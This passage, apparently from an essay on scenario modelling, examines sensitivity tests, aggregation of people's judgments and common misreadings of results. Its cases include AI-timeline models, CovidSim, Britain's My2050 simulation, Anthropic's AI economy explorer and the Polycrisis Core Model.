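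New evidence had a smaller effect over the following months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's central date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The shape of the time-horizon curve now affects the forecast only for users who select the time-horizon method instead of the default.

Kokotajlo was not sure that he should have left his other inputs unchanged. If time horizons grow at a steady rate, he would interpret them differently, and might then require a different horizon for an Automated Coder. One-at-a-time tests have this weakness in general. They hold the other inputs fixed even when a person who changed her mind about one would also change her mind about others, so they sometimes combine inputs in a way nobody believes.

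The AI Futures Project also ran a global sensitivity test by simulating the model with many combinations of inputs. It then sorted the simulations by their results, a method Reed and colleagues call factor mapping. In 17 percent of all simulations, improvements in research taste alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed take less than 70 percent as long as the one before. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35 percent, so simulations with an early superhuman coder tended to have faster progress afterwards.

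Part of that link comes from the inputs, because the project specified that fast improvement in coding tends to accompany fast improvement in research taste. Kokotajlo doubted the overall pattern because, if the milestone comes late, companies will have so much computing power by then that progress afterwards could be extremely fast. A user who shares his doubt would need to change the correlations as well as the individual ranges.

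Global tests are easier to follow in a smaller model. METR's alternative has eight parameters. To test each one, METR fixed it at a series of values while drawing the others at random, and recorded the median year in which AI automates 99 percent of its own research and development. Two parameters accounted for most of the variation: how quickly further software improvements become harder, and how much improvement it takes to automate more tasks. With the first fixed near the top of its range, the median was still 2034. Fixing the second moved the median into 2036 only at a value where software had to become 37 times as efficient for automation to rise from 50 to 73 percent. Dates well beyond 2036 required high values of both.

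In METR's simulations, labour and computing power both grow so quickly that their relative importance has little effect on the results. METR had expected that readers might think it would also matter a great deal. Without the sensitivity test, a reader could spend a long time arguing about that number.

### From 940 inputs to three

Of the models discussed here, CovidSim has had the most thorough published test. In 2021 researchers from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland reported how uncertainty in its inputs affected its predictions. They counted 940 inputs, but many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the scenarios they studied. They chose 60 to vary, with advice from the Imperial team, and narrowed these to 19 after three exploratory rounds.

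Testing every combination of a high and a low value for 19 inputs would take 524,288 runs. The researchers used 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios and chose them adaptively, concentrating on the inputs that had the most effect. Both scenarios combined social distancing, closures of schools and universities, isolation of suspected cases and household quarantine. The stricter one imposed distancing and closures when weekly intensive-care admissions passed 60, and the looser one did so when they passed 400.

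Three inputs explained about half the variance in deaths under the stricter scenario and two-thirds under the looser one. They were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before case isolation began, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Interactions among the 19 inputs accounted for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variance, so testing one input at a time would have missed some of the uncertainty but probably not its main causes.

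The model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. Measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, uncertainty averaged about 20 percent for the inputs. For predicted deaths, it was 61 percent under the stricter scenario, about three times as much, and 39 percent under the looser one, about twice as much.

Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The mean prediction in the new test was almost twice that, and five or six times that was possible, though unlikely. Under the looser scenario, a run with the default inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs reached that number in less than 200. A government planning hospital beds would need to know this range of outcomes, which a single figure could not show.

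Deaths recorded in Britain were clearly higher than even the wide range for the stricter scenario, and the looser scenario fitted only somewhat better. The researchers had held some important assumptions fixed within each scenario, including how many people each patient infects at the start of the epidemic and the thresholds for imposing restrictions. They also concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. They added that Report 9 had not claimed to predict the death toll of the following months.

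### Missing causes and guessed ranges

The CovidSim researchers stated that their results depended on the model's structure, which they could not change. Every sensitivity test has this limit. A test of the committee's three inputs cannot show the effect of a crowded café, because no input links rain to spending. In the small CIB matrix, adding a fourth descriptor that gave scores of 3 and −3 to the states of descriptor 1 would remove (B,A,A), just as erasing the influence of descriptor 3 would. Nobody could discover that this descriptor was missing by testing the scores already in the table.

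A sensitivity test can cover doubts about a model's structure if somebody has built alternative structures. Reed and colleagues treat the choice between two structures as another factor to vary, and the AI Futures Model's menu of methods allows a limited test of this kind.

Lifland tries to account for what the model still leaves out. According to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, the model with his inputs gave a 10 percent chance that coding would be automated after 2062, but he moved that date to 2085. The adjustment is a guess, but without it he would have been assuming that the simulations covered every way the forecast could be wrong.

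The ranges in a test are often guesses too, and they can determine its outcome. Suppose the school fair committee narrows its range for the share who stay home from 25–75 percent to 45–55 percent. That input then explains 9 percent of the variance in takings instead of 69 percent, and the number of visitors becomes the most important input. The ranking changes only because the committee has become more confident about the effect of rain, perhaps for no good reason.

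On the website for Davidson's model, Epoch AI published an "aggressive" set of simulations alongside its main set, with a different range for the computing power needed to automate all productive tasks. Readers could compare the two sets to see how much the results depended on that range. Epoch AI also ranked the inputs by importance, though it called the ranking superficial.

The CovidSim researchers had the same difficulty choosing ranges. For some inputs they allowed values up to 20 percent above or below the default, and they acknowledged that they could just as well have chosen 15 percent. They measured how much uncertainty grows by comparing the spread of the results with the spread of the inputs, which partly compensates for an arbitrary range but cannot correct one centred on the wrong value.

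The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, sets a strict standard for such ranges in its guidance on cost estimates. *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* requires analysts to document where each variation comes from and rejects tests that simply move inputs up and down by a subjective percentage. Builders of scenario models could not always meet that standard, because they often have no data to derive a range from. They could still publish a reason for each range next to the default, as they do for the judgments themselves. A user who disagreed could then rerun the test with a wider range and would know which assumption she was rejecting.

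## What is gained by collecting other people's judgments

A model's builders choose the ranges for its sensitivity tests, and other people may hold views outside those ranges. An editable model lets them enter their own numbers. The benefit depends on whether one person studies her own result, two people compare theirs, or an organisation combines the results of many people.

### One user, two users, thousands

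A user working alone can learn what her views imply. In March 2011 Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change launched My2050, a web simulation in which players set 14 sliders, such as nuclear power and home insulation, to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 80 percent. An independent review for the department, *Evaluation and learning from the 2050 public engagement programme* (Comber and Sheikh, 2011), reports that 426 of 500 randomly chosen players changed their settings after a first draft. At a workshop on the 2050 Calculator, the fuller model behind My2050, one participant who had been happy with offshore wind farms came to see them as "a drop in the ocean".

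Two users can find which input accounts for the difference between their results. Suppose one parent accepts the school fair committee's inputs and gets $1,000 for a wet day. Another expects 500 visitors on a dry day, thinks 75 percent of them would stay home in the rain, and puts spending at $4 each, which gives $500. They try each of the second parent's numbers in the first parent's version, leaving the other inputs unchanged. The number of visitors raises the takings to $1,250, spending lowers them to $800, and the share who stay home lowers them to $500. Since the first two changes cancel out when combined, the parents can stop arguing about spending and look for evidence about how many people stay home when it rains.

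My2050's designers meant players to compare and discuss their results in this way. They dropped the feature after the project's objectives changed during development, so players could see other people's results but not debate them within the simulation.

An organisation that pools entries wants to know what a whole group thinks. This is harder, because different ways of combining the entries can give different answers.

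### Averages that erase a view or invent one

In the small three-descriptor matrix, state A of descriptor 3 pushes descriptor 1 towards state B. The scenario (B,A,A) is consistent only if the strength of this influence is at least 1, while (A,A,C) is consistent at any strength. Suppose Anna rates this influence 0 and Ben rates it 3. Anna gets only (A,A,C), and Ben gets both scenarios. Their average, 1.5, also gives both, so the pooled result is the same as Ben's and doesn't show that Anna's rating ruled out (B,A,A).

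A larger group would have the same problem. If some people enter 0 and the rest enter 3, the average reaches the threshold as soon as a third of the group enters 3. The pooled model would then show two stable futures even though two-thirds of the group believe in only one.

Averaging can also produce a future that nobody believes in. Carla agrees with Ben about the first influence but thinks state A of descriptor 2 promotes state A of descriptor 3 less strongly. The table shows the result of averaging her scores with Anna's.

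| | Strength of 3A's influence on descriptor 1 | Scores that 2A gives to 3A, 3B and 3C | Consistent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 0 | 2, −1, −1 | (A,A,C) |
| **Carla** | 3 | 1, −2, 1 | (A,A,C) |
| **Average** | 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | (A,A,C) and (B,A,A) |

Both women reject (B,A,A), but for different reasons. In Anna's matrix, descriptor 1 is in the wrong state by two points. In Carla's, descriptor 3 is in the wrong state by one point. Each of these descriptors passes the test in the other woman's matrix by a wide enough margin that it also passes when the two matrices are averaged.

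A scenario that is consistent in everyone's matrix is also consistent in the averaged matrix. A scenario is consistent if none of its states scores lower than a rival state, and a state's lead over a rival in the averaged matrix is the average of its leads in the individual matrices. If none of those leads is negative, their average can't be negative either.

The alternative is to run each person's matrix separately and report the spread. Here (A,A,C) is consistent for all three and (B,A,A) only for Ben. Every result then comes from a set of judgments that somebody holds. The spread takes longer to read than a single answer. Readers may also mistake it for a probability, but "one person in three" describes the group's opinions, not the chance of (B,A,A).

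Averaging works better when people are estimating the same quantity and their errors are independent, such as when several parents guess how many visitors will come. If Anna and Ben have rival theories of how the system works, the average of 1.5 represents neither theory.

### What 10,980 Americans expect from AI

Korinek and colleagues had to choose between these methods when they ran survey answers through their economic model. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 American adults from its online panel between 11 and 23 August 2026. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, gender, education, race, region and income.

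The five questions correspond to the five inputs of the Econ Scenario Explorer. For capabilities, respondents saw eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-winning discovery, and said when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. The next table gives the answers for 2030, converted into the model's inputs.

| | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario |
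|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: share of the economy's tasks | 44% | 20% to 59% | 30% |
| Adoption: how often people use AI for them | 40% | 22% to 61% | 40% |
| Autonomy: share of use that replaces the worker | 47% | 25% to 65% | 75% |
| Productivity: gain each time | 55% | 9% to 177% | 57% |
| Adjustment: time to find a job in a new occupation | 8 months | 5 to 20 months | About 6 months |

Korinek and colleagues got their main results by running the model separately for each respondent and taking the median of each outcome. Median GDP in 2030 was 8.6 percent higher than without AI, and median unemployment was 4.6 percent, both close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent and unemployment from 4 to 6 percent. The median alone would have hidden the roughly 10 percent of respondents whose views, according to Anthropic's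 web page, are in line with the extreme scenario, though the page gives no criterion for "in line".

Pooling the answers before running the model would have given a somewhat different result. The report's simpler equations, which leave out unemployment, give a GDP increase of about 11 percent for the five median answers. For the substantial scenario, they give 9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the full model, so the full model would probably give about 10 percent for the median answers. Anthropic's page gives the same figure for the "typical respondent". That figure may be 8.6 percent rounded to 10, or it may come from running the model on the median answers. The technical report's introduction describes running the model on the median answers, while its appendix describes running it for each person.

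The main results come from 3,259 people, far fewer than the headline sample. Each respondent answered questions about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random, and the model uses only the answers for 2030. It also requires all five answers from the same person, which excludes anyone who answered "not sure" to any of them. This removed many of the least certain respondents, so the spread of results leaves out part of the public's uncertainty about AI.

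How the answers are converted into model inputs matters even more. Someone who expects AI to master six of the eight tasks gets a capabilities input of 6/8 × 95 percent × 62 percent = 44 percent, where 62 percent is knowledge work's share of the economy's tasks. But Korinek and colleagues also asked employed people what share of their working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well by 2030. The median knowledge worker said 27 percent, while the list of eight tasks implied 71 percent (6/8 × 95 percent). Using 27 percent would lower the capabilities input to 17 percent, below even the modest scenario. With the other four medians unchanged, the simpler equations would give a GDP gain of about 4 percent instead of 11.

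The model calculated these economic outcomes from respondents' answers to five questions about AI and its effects on work. Respondents did not predict the outcomes themselves, so one who expects mass unemployment could appear in the results as expecting 5 percent unemployment. She had no opportunity to see that figure and revise her answers.

### Who used Britain's energy simulation

My2050 let players see the consequences of their choices before submitting them, but the players were self-selected. About 50,000 people used the site in its first 26 days, and more than 10,000 submitted a set of choices, known as a pathway. *Opening up the energy debate* (Aylett, 2014) puts the total at over 17,000 by January 2014.

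In *Carbon reduction scenarios for 2050*, Allen and Chatterton analysed the 10,983 British entries submitted by the end of June 2011. Almost half arrived on launch day, when the BBC covered the project. People aged 16 to 45 were overrepresented, as were London and the south of England. The site didn't ask about gender or education, so the researchers couldn't correct for them. Comber and Sheikh report that 48 percent of the early players were "very concerned" about climate change, compared with 28 percent of the public in a separate survey.

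Players of the simulation could submit a pathway only if it cut emissions by at least 80 percent, so nobody could record a preference for a smaller cut. The sliders showed no costs. The wording may also have influenced players, since the top setting for business efficiency read "stellar improvements" while the top setting for cooler homes read "time to put jumpers on!"

About 85 percent of the pathways were unique, and only 122 people chose the most popular one. Allen and Chatterton therefore built a "preferred pathway" from the most popular setting of each slider. It cut emissions by 84 percent but wastefully supplied more energy than the country would need, which they could fix by lowering offshore wind by one setting. As with Anna and Carla's average, combining the most popular settings could produce a pathway that nobody had chosen.

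A recruited sample can solve the problem of who takes part. In *Effects of exemplar scenarios on public preferences for energy futures*, Demski, Spence and Pidgeon used My2050 with a nationally representative British sample, but found that the example scenarios they showed people influenced their stated preferences. Chatterton (2017), in *Public engagement*, concluded that such tools can engage people with the complexities of an energy transition but need careful design because of this influence. The defaults and ready-made scenarios on other models' pages could have a similar effect.

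### Did any decision change?

Public comments changed the calculator. DECC published the full model in July 2010 with a call for evidence, which drew over 100 responses from academics, interest groups and members of the public. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 2nd March 2011* (2011), the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, said the updated analysis reflected suggestions from those responses. HM Government's *2050 Pathways Analysis* (2011) lists changes to the treatment of hydrogen and a new choice of fuels for power stations that capture their carbon.

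The calculator also influenced policy through the officials who used it. They noticed that Britain might need to double its electricity use by 2050, and Aylett says this helped inspire a reform of the electricity market. Imperial College London reports that the government used the calculator's key messages in its 2011 emissions strategy. The team drew these lessons from the model, though, not from a count of what the public wanted.

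None of these accounts mentions a decision that the My2050 entries changed. DECC had said the entries would "feed into the debate", and Comber and Sheikh expected them to inform decisions. The government published three scenarios for 2050 that December, but Allen and Chatterton found no documented comparison of those scenarios with public opinion, and made one themselves. The preferred pathway was most like the scenario with more carbon capture and bioenergy, and least like the one with more nuclear power.

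About 100 written responses had a clearer effect than 10,000 pathways. One likely reason is that when a respondent explains what is wrong with the treatment of hydrogen, officials know what to fix. They can't tell from a slider setting why the player chose it, although My2050 did include a box for comments.

### Expert panels without experts

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and some researchers now simulate them. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* describes a test on Germany's energy transition in which one AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, which requires 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, slightly more than the Polycrisis Core Model has. For each item, the simulated experts stated their positions,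 argued, and then had to agree on one outcome.

The same AI then played ten stakeholders, including industry, labour unions, households and environmental groups, who chose among four pathways to 2050. Each stakeholder r gave each criterion c, such as cost or fairness, a weight w. The panel agreed on a score s for each pathway p on each criterion. The value of a pathway was the average over all R stakeholders:

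Vₚ = (1/R) Σᵣ Σ꜀ wᵣ꜀ sₚ꜀.

Because this formula only adds and multiplies by shared scores, averaging the weights first gives the same ranking as averaging the stakeholders' results. In a cross-impact matrix, the order of pooling matters. But the result here depends on who is on the panel. The researchers gave households one vote out of ten, the same as investors. They also instructed the panel to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so its choice of such a pathway is weak evidence of what stakeholders would want.

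The method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at a cost that poorer countries and small research groups could afford. Readers can look up the argument behind any score in the full discussion, which runs to more than 250,000 words. Few human panels allow this. Users can also change the panel's membership and see whether the conclusion holds. A simulated union representative may raise an objection that a group of engineers would miss.

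The panel cannot show how many people hold a view, and no union member has authorised the simulated one to accept a compromise on her behalf. One AI plays all five characters, so they draw on the same training data and may share its errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. The paper suggests using several different AI models instead, which would help somewhat, but it reports no comparison with a human panel.

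### Do editable models make decisions more democratic?

Homer-Dixon hopes that the Polycrisis Core Model will help democratize decisions. This assumes that people can use such models, that a broad range of people do, and that decision-makers respond.

My2050 shows that the public can use a simplified model. The median visit lasted about 13 minutes, and its 14 sliders replaced more than 40 choices in the full calculator. It is less clear how well players understood their choices. Over 90 percent said they would be happy to live in the world they had created, although many of those worlds required large changes in personal behaviour. A table of 1,832 judgments would need far more simplification, and whoever simplified it would decide which disagreements the public could express.

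The evidence on who takes part is mixed. My2050 reached many young people, as DECC had hoped, but it mostly attracted those who already cared about climate change. Anthropic's survey reached a broader public, but respondents did not see what their answers implied. The study by Demski and her colleagues shows that researchers can combine a representative sample with a working model, but they have to recruit participants rather than just publish a web page.

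The last premise has the weakest support. DECC commissioned My2050 from Delib, a digital democracy company, and held the entries, so its officials were unusually well placed to act on the results, but no documented decision followed from them. Comber and Sheikh distinguish research into public opinion from democratic deliberation, which rests on citizens' right to contribute to decisions that affect them. Allen and Chatterton suggested that the government say whether and how it would use the responses. An organisation could go further by naming the decision the entries will inform before it collects them, and publishing a reply afterwards. Homer-Dixon's slides don't name any government or agency that has agreed to consider what people do with the matrix.

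## How users misread the results

Users can easily make honest mistakes when they read the results of a published scenario model. For example, a parent who opens the school fair page sees that a wet day brings in $1,000. She may expect $1,000, although it might not rain. She may treat the total as exact, although "half stay home" was a round guess, or assume that the committee chose "half" because it was neutral. If she tries two other spending figures and the fair still makes a profit, she may conclude that it always will.

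### From "if" to "will"

Korinek and colleagues write in their technical report that the three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 "are not predictions". Anthropic is less careful on the explorer's web page, where it invites visitors to "make your own predictions". Economists often call whatever a model implies a prediction, however doubtful the inputs, but most other people use the word for a claim about what will happen.

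Reporters mostly did not present the scenarios as forecasts. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* reports that the researchers did not say which outcome was more likely. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) makes the same point and adds that the model does not account for whether anyone can afford to buy the extra output. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* quotes Peter McCrory, one of the economists, saying the scenarios "are not predetermined".

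Some headlines made the scenarios sound like forecasts. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* has a headline saying that Anthropic "sees US GDP soar 32% by 2030". That figure comes only from the extreme scenario, and the article itself explains that the scenarios are not forecasts. The News International's *Anthropic’s new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026) uses both "predicts" and "could" in its headline.

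Some articles also contained smaller slips:

- Axios introduced the scenarios as paths for how AI "will transform the economy", but in the modest one its effect is hard to see in national statistics.
- NPR reported that the average survey respondent "projects" more economic growth. The survey asked about AI, and the model calculated the growth.
- Nolan wrote that AI in the extreme scenario creates essentially no new jobs to replace those it takes. Anthropic had written that it creates no new *knowledge tasks*. Employment outside knowledge work grows in all three scenarios.

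In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the twelve months before 2030. Korinek and colleagues add that incomes would double every five years "if this rate were sustained". Anthropic left out that condition on its web page, which describes growth of 15 percent a year "leading the economy to double in size every 4.5 years". Nolan and Business Today both repeated the mistake. In the model, GDP at the start of 2030 is only 40 percent higher than in mid-2026. At 15 percent a year, doubling from the 2030 level would take until mid-2034, but the model stops in 2030.

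Two articles are weak evidence, but they show how news coverage can leave out a condition stated in a technical report if the public summary omits it. Putting the condition in the same sentence as the number could help prevent this.

Treating a scenario as a prediction also confuses debate about it. Nolan contrasted Anthropic's scenarios with an essay in which the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll, who had reviewed a draft of Anthropic's report, listed five conditions for explosive growth, including unusually fast adoption, enough demand for the new output, and no major AI-related cyber incidents. Someone can share all his doubts and still accept that growth would reach 15 percent if the extreme scenario's inputs came true and nothing else intervened. A visitor who doubts that adoption will be so fast can enter a lower number.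 The model leaves out demand and cyber incidents, so doubts about them are objections to its structure.

### What the decimals hide

In the explorer's extreme scenario, GDP is $44.4 trillion, 32.4 percent more than without AI. The inputs behind these figures are much less precise. The values for capabilities, adoption and autonomy are all round percentages, which Korinek and colleagues label as scenario assumptions.

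Their report also tests two numbers that the explorer's five questions don't cover. One is how readily the economy adds capital, such as data centres, when the return on it rises. The other is how slowly pay in knowledge work adjusts when demand for workers falls. The next table shows how much changing each number affects the extreme scenario's results.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Published result | Range when the supply of capital varies | Range when the speed of pay adjustment varies |
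|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +32.4% | +21.3% to +43.3% | +29.2% to +36.6% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +9.7% | −9.2% to +30.1% | +1.6% to +11.9% |
| Pay in knowledge work, compared with no AI | −11.5% | Not reported | −42.2% to +2.8% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 17.9% | Not reported | 2.6% to 24.0% |

The first range for GDP runs from about $41 trillion to $48 trillion, so the last digit of "$44.4 trillion" carries no information about the real economy. The unemployment figure is even less certain because it depends on how quickly pay adjusts. Knowledge workers keep their jobs but take a pay cut of more than 40 percent if pay adjusts at once, while almost a quarter of them are unemployed if it adjusts very slowly.

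Decimals are still useful for comparing two runs of the same model. The modest scenario raises overall unemployment from 3.8 to 3.9 percent, and rounding to whole numbers would hide the difference. But users are mistaken if they assume that a result calculated to a tenth of a point predicts actual unemployment that accurately.

The explorer could reduce misreading by showing a range next to the central figure, such as "21 to 43 percent, depending on how fast companies can add capital." But readers may think the range covers all the uncertainty, when it covers only one source. Its ends are also not equally plausible, because one assumes that capital responds weakly and the other that it responds without limit.

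In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues use an example from climate research to show how a range can mislead. When scientists narrowed the estimated range for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, they may have made its upper end look like a limit on warming. The editors therefore ask modellers to put relevance before precision. For a range on a web page, this means naming the assumption that produces each end.

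### "In every scenario"

Anthropic's page reports that average wages rise in all three scenarios, by 0.7, 2.1 and 9.7 percent compared with an economy without AI. All three scenarios assume the same supply of capital. When Korinek and colleagues made capital harder to add, average wages fell by 1.6 percent in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent in the extreme one. A visitor who sees wages rise in every scenario, and again after moving a slider or two, may conclude that AI raises average wages without realizing that the result depends on the capital assumption.

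The page reports that AI "grows the economy in every scenario". That result comes largely from the inputs, since even the modest scenario assumes that AI makes each task it affects 35 percent more productive. By contrast, about 30 percent of the Americans in Anthropic's survey expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it.

Axios also wrote that AI shifts income from workers to investors "in every scenario". This finding is more robust, because workers' share of income, which is 60 percent without AI, stays below 50 percent in the extreme scenario however readily the economy adds capital. But it still comes from a single set of equations.

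Combinations between the published scenarios can also give surprising results. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capabilities, adoption and productivity with the extreme scenario's disruption to workers, and make capital hard to add. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but restoring knowledge workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain. In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what knowledge workers lose, so a user who looked only at that scenario might think compensating them would always be affordable.

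The remedy is to publish each finding with the conditions that would reverse it. These can be stated briefly, as in "Average wages rise, unless capital is slow to expand." The builders also have to state what the model leaves out, because users can't discover that by moving the sliders. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the systems scientist John Sterman, who holds that a model's most important assumptions are the ones missing from its equations.

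Some evidence suggests that plain statements of this kind reach readers. Anthropic lists the model's main omissions at the bottom of its page. Nolan quoted most of the list word for word, and Axios described the same omissions in its own words, adding political opposition to data centres. These examples show that journalists will pass on a short, clear list, but not whether their readers then trusted the numbers any less.

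### Is a weight a probability?

The Polycrisis Core Model raises a harder problem because its builders have themselves described its results as probable. In August 2025, Homer-Dixon and colleagues wrote that the model "predicts the entire global system's most likely future states" and called its consistent scenarios the world's most probable futures. A year later, Homer-Dixon more cautiously called them "stable, and therefore plausible", but still concluded that "most of humanity's likely futures are bad". The institute's web page describes them only as patterns the global system "could settle into".

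Consistent scenarios are not necessarily the most probable. The synopsis argues that they are, because they reinforce themselves and therefore last, but a scenario can last only once the world has reached it. The model's succession steps are not years, so it can't show whether the world will reach any of these scenarios by 2040.

A scenario can also be more probable than each of its rivals and still be improbable. In version 2.5, the 11 consistent scenarios had 4,049,989 rivals. For the 11 to have a combined chance of 50 percent, each would have to be about 370,000 times as likely as the average rival. If each were 1,000 times as likely, their combined chance would be less than 0.3 percent.

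Scenario planners have long disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, recalls that the first generation of planners, at the oil company Shell and the consultancies SRI International and GBN, firmly opposed it. Others defend Bayesian probabilities, which express degrees of belief and openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgment. Homer-Dixon describes the Cascade team's scores as Bayesian too.

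CIB does not turn the team's confidence into a probability. It treats a state that outscores the alternatives by one point the same as one that outscores them by ten. Some versions of cross-impact analysis produce probabilities, but experts must first supply probabilities as inputs.

#### Counting combinations

A scenario's weight looks more like a probability because users can express it as a share of all starting scenarios. In the small three-descriptor matrix, 5 of the 12 starting scenarios (42 percent) end in (A,A,C) under the local succession rule. That share would be the probability of (A,A,C) only if all 12 starting scenarios were equally likely and the world followed the rule.

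Equal counting makes the share depend on how finely the modellers divide the states. Suppose they split state B of descriptor 2 into two halves that give and receive the same scores as the original. There are now 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 starting scenarios. Two of the five that led to (A,A,C) contained the split state, so they become four, and the share is 7 of 18, or 39 percent. With n copies of the state, it is

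(3 + 2n) / (6 + 6n),

which falls towards one third as n grows. Splitting other states has larger effects, as the next table shows. Where a split also duplicates a consistent scenario, the table counts the copies together.

| Change to the matrix | Starting scenarios | Ending in (A,A,C) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Descriptor 2, state B split in two | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| Descriptor 3, state C split in two | 16 | 8 | 50% |
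| Descriptor 3, state A split in two | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Descriptor 3, state A split into ten | 48 | 5 | 10% |

Nothing about the system has changed in any of these rows. The modellers have only given some of its conditions more names.

The Cascade team had to make such choices too. Its conflict descriptor has one peaceful state (low violence) and four violent ones (non-state violence, civil or proxy war, international war and great power war), so low violence appears in a fifth of all starting scenarios. If the team had merged the three kinds of war into one state, low violence would appear in a third. This would probably change the weight of the Hope scenario, which includes low violence, but nobody can calculate the effect without new scores for the merged state.

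The model's result for today's world also shows that a scenario's weight is not its probability. In the August 2026 slides, Homer-Dixon reports that without intervention, the current state of the world moves to a scenario called "Deterioration". About 1.8 million starting scenarios, or 44 percent, end there. But someone who starts the model from today's world gets Deterioration every time, so the 44 percent does not describe today's prospects. Similarly, Hope's share of the starting scenarios rose from 0.3 to 1.7 percent in a year because the team revised the model, so the increase does not mean that humanity's chances improved sixfold.

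At least one careful reader has treated the weights as odds. Wolf Willow's *Raging Against the Dying Light*, a blog post about an advance copy of the synopsis, reports that "99.75% of the stable ones" represent decline or collapse and calls Hope a longshot. In the synopsis, ten of the 11 stable scenarios, or 91 percent, are bad. The post's figure is the share of all *starting* scenarios left after subtracting the 0.25 percent that lead to Hope. It therefore includes starting scenarios that reached none of the 11, since the post's own shares for the three futures add up to only about 87 percent. The post discusses the model's coarseness at length, and the synopsis had already called these futures the most likely ones.

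#### What weight is good for

The best defence of weight is that nobody knows which shocks the world will face or where they will push it. Other things being equal, a future that many combinations lead to is therefore easier to fall into than one that few lead to. Homer-Dixon makes only this more modest claim when comparing weight to a basin's width.

Large differences in weight also persist despite some arbitrary choices. Splitting a state into two identical halves can at most double a scenario's weight, and it never reduces another scenario's. Deterioration's weight is about 27 times Hope's, so making the two equal would take at least five such splits, nearly all of them favouring Hope as much as possible. If the scores and the succession rule are sound, users can therefore conclude fairly safely that far more combinations lead to Deterioration than to Hope, but they can't safely rank two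 scenarios whose weights differ by a fifth.

A clearer display would state what the number counts, such as "67,000 of 4.05 million starting combinations, each counted once". The team could add a second count limited to scenarios similar to today's world. Changing one descriptor gives 34 other scenarios, and changing two gives another 521. The share of these 555 that leads to each future would still not be a probability, but it would leave out millions of worlds that look nothing like the present one.

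### The pull of the first number

Every input on an editable page needs a starting value, which visitors can mistake for the normal or official one. Newspapers made this mistake when they attributed the AI Futures Model's defaults to Daniel Kokotajlo. Changing the defaults to his estimates made the attribution correct, but the defaults still weren't neutral.

Default values are choices, even when good evidence supports them. En-ROADS, a climate simulator with adjustable policies such as carbon prices, bases its default values and input limits on an extensive literature review, according to Climate Interactive's *The Science Behind Our Simulators*. Users can change many of the scientific and economic values in a separate "Assumptions" view. This view helps show that the model contains assumptions as well as policies, but only to users who open it.

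Anthropic's page has no single default future, but before visitors answer the five questions, it describes the three scenarios, including the substantial one, in which AI can do half of all knowledge work. People asked for an estimate tend to stay near a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The labels may add to this effect, since a scenario placed between "modest" and "extreme" looks like the sensible middle, though Korinek and colleagues give that scenario no special status.

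The My2050 study by Demski and her colleagues is the closest evidence for such an effect with an editable scenario model. But it was about energy preferences, so it can't show how large the effect would be on expectations about AI.

A page can reduce the default's influence on a visitor by asking for her own estimate before it shows anyone else's. She would then see the default beside her answer and could decide whether the reasons for it should change her mind. This works well for questions about everyday experience, such as how often people will use AI at work, but badly for technical inputs, because a visitor who has never heard of the elasticity of substitution can only guess.

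Users need some guidance, but it can influence their answers. Before asking how long a worker displaced by AI would need to find a job, Anthropic told survey respondents that a normal job search takes about three months. Without that figure, many people would have had no idea where to begin, but a different one might have changed the median answer. Anthropic could have measured this effect by giving half the respondents another true figure, such as that about 22 percent of unemployed people find work within a month.

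### Testing the readers as well as the model

Builders usually test the model but not whether users understand its results. Climate Interactive compares the output of En-ROADS with real data since 1990 and with other climate models. These checks can show that the simulator behaves sensibly, but not that users read it correctly. The organisation also says that World Climate, a game in which players negotiate as countries and test their agreement in the simulator C-ROADS, fosters insight and empathy. Its account of the science gives no sample, comparison group or result to support this.

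Even a large improvement in players' knowledge after such a game would be hard to interpret, because the players also listen to a facilitator, argue with one another and take on roles, any of which could teach them something. To isolate the simulator's contribution, researchers would need a second group that plays the same game with printed results. They would also have to test whether players understand what the results mean, since a player may learn that early cuts in emissions matter and still believe that the temperature on the screen is a forecast.

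The AI scenario models need their own tests of whether users understand the results. On its page, Anthropic thanks 18 economists for reviewing the technical report but mentions no such test. The Cascade team's comparison with Claude tested the scores but not how people interpret the outcome.

Anthropic could run a cheap, basic experiment by randomly showing visitors either the current page or a new version. In the new version, visitors would enter their own estimates before seeing the results, and each result would be given as a range next to the condition it depends on. Both groups would then answer the same questions, such as whether Anthropic expects the extreme scenario to happen and whether average wages could fall. If half the visitors to the current page misread it and 40 percent misread the new one, the experiment would need just under 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent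 chance of detecting the difference.

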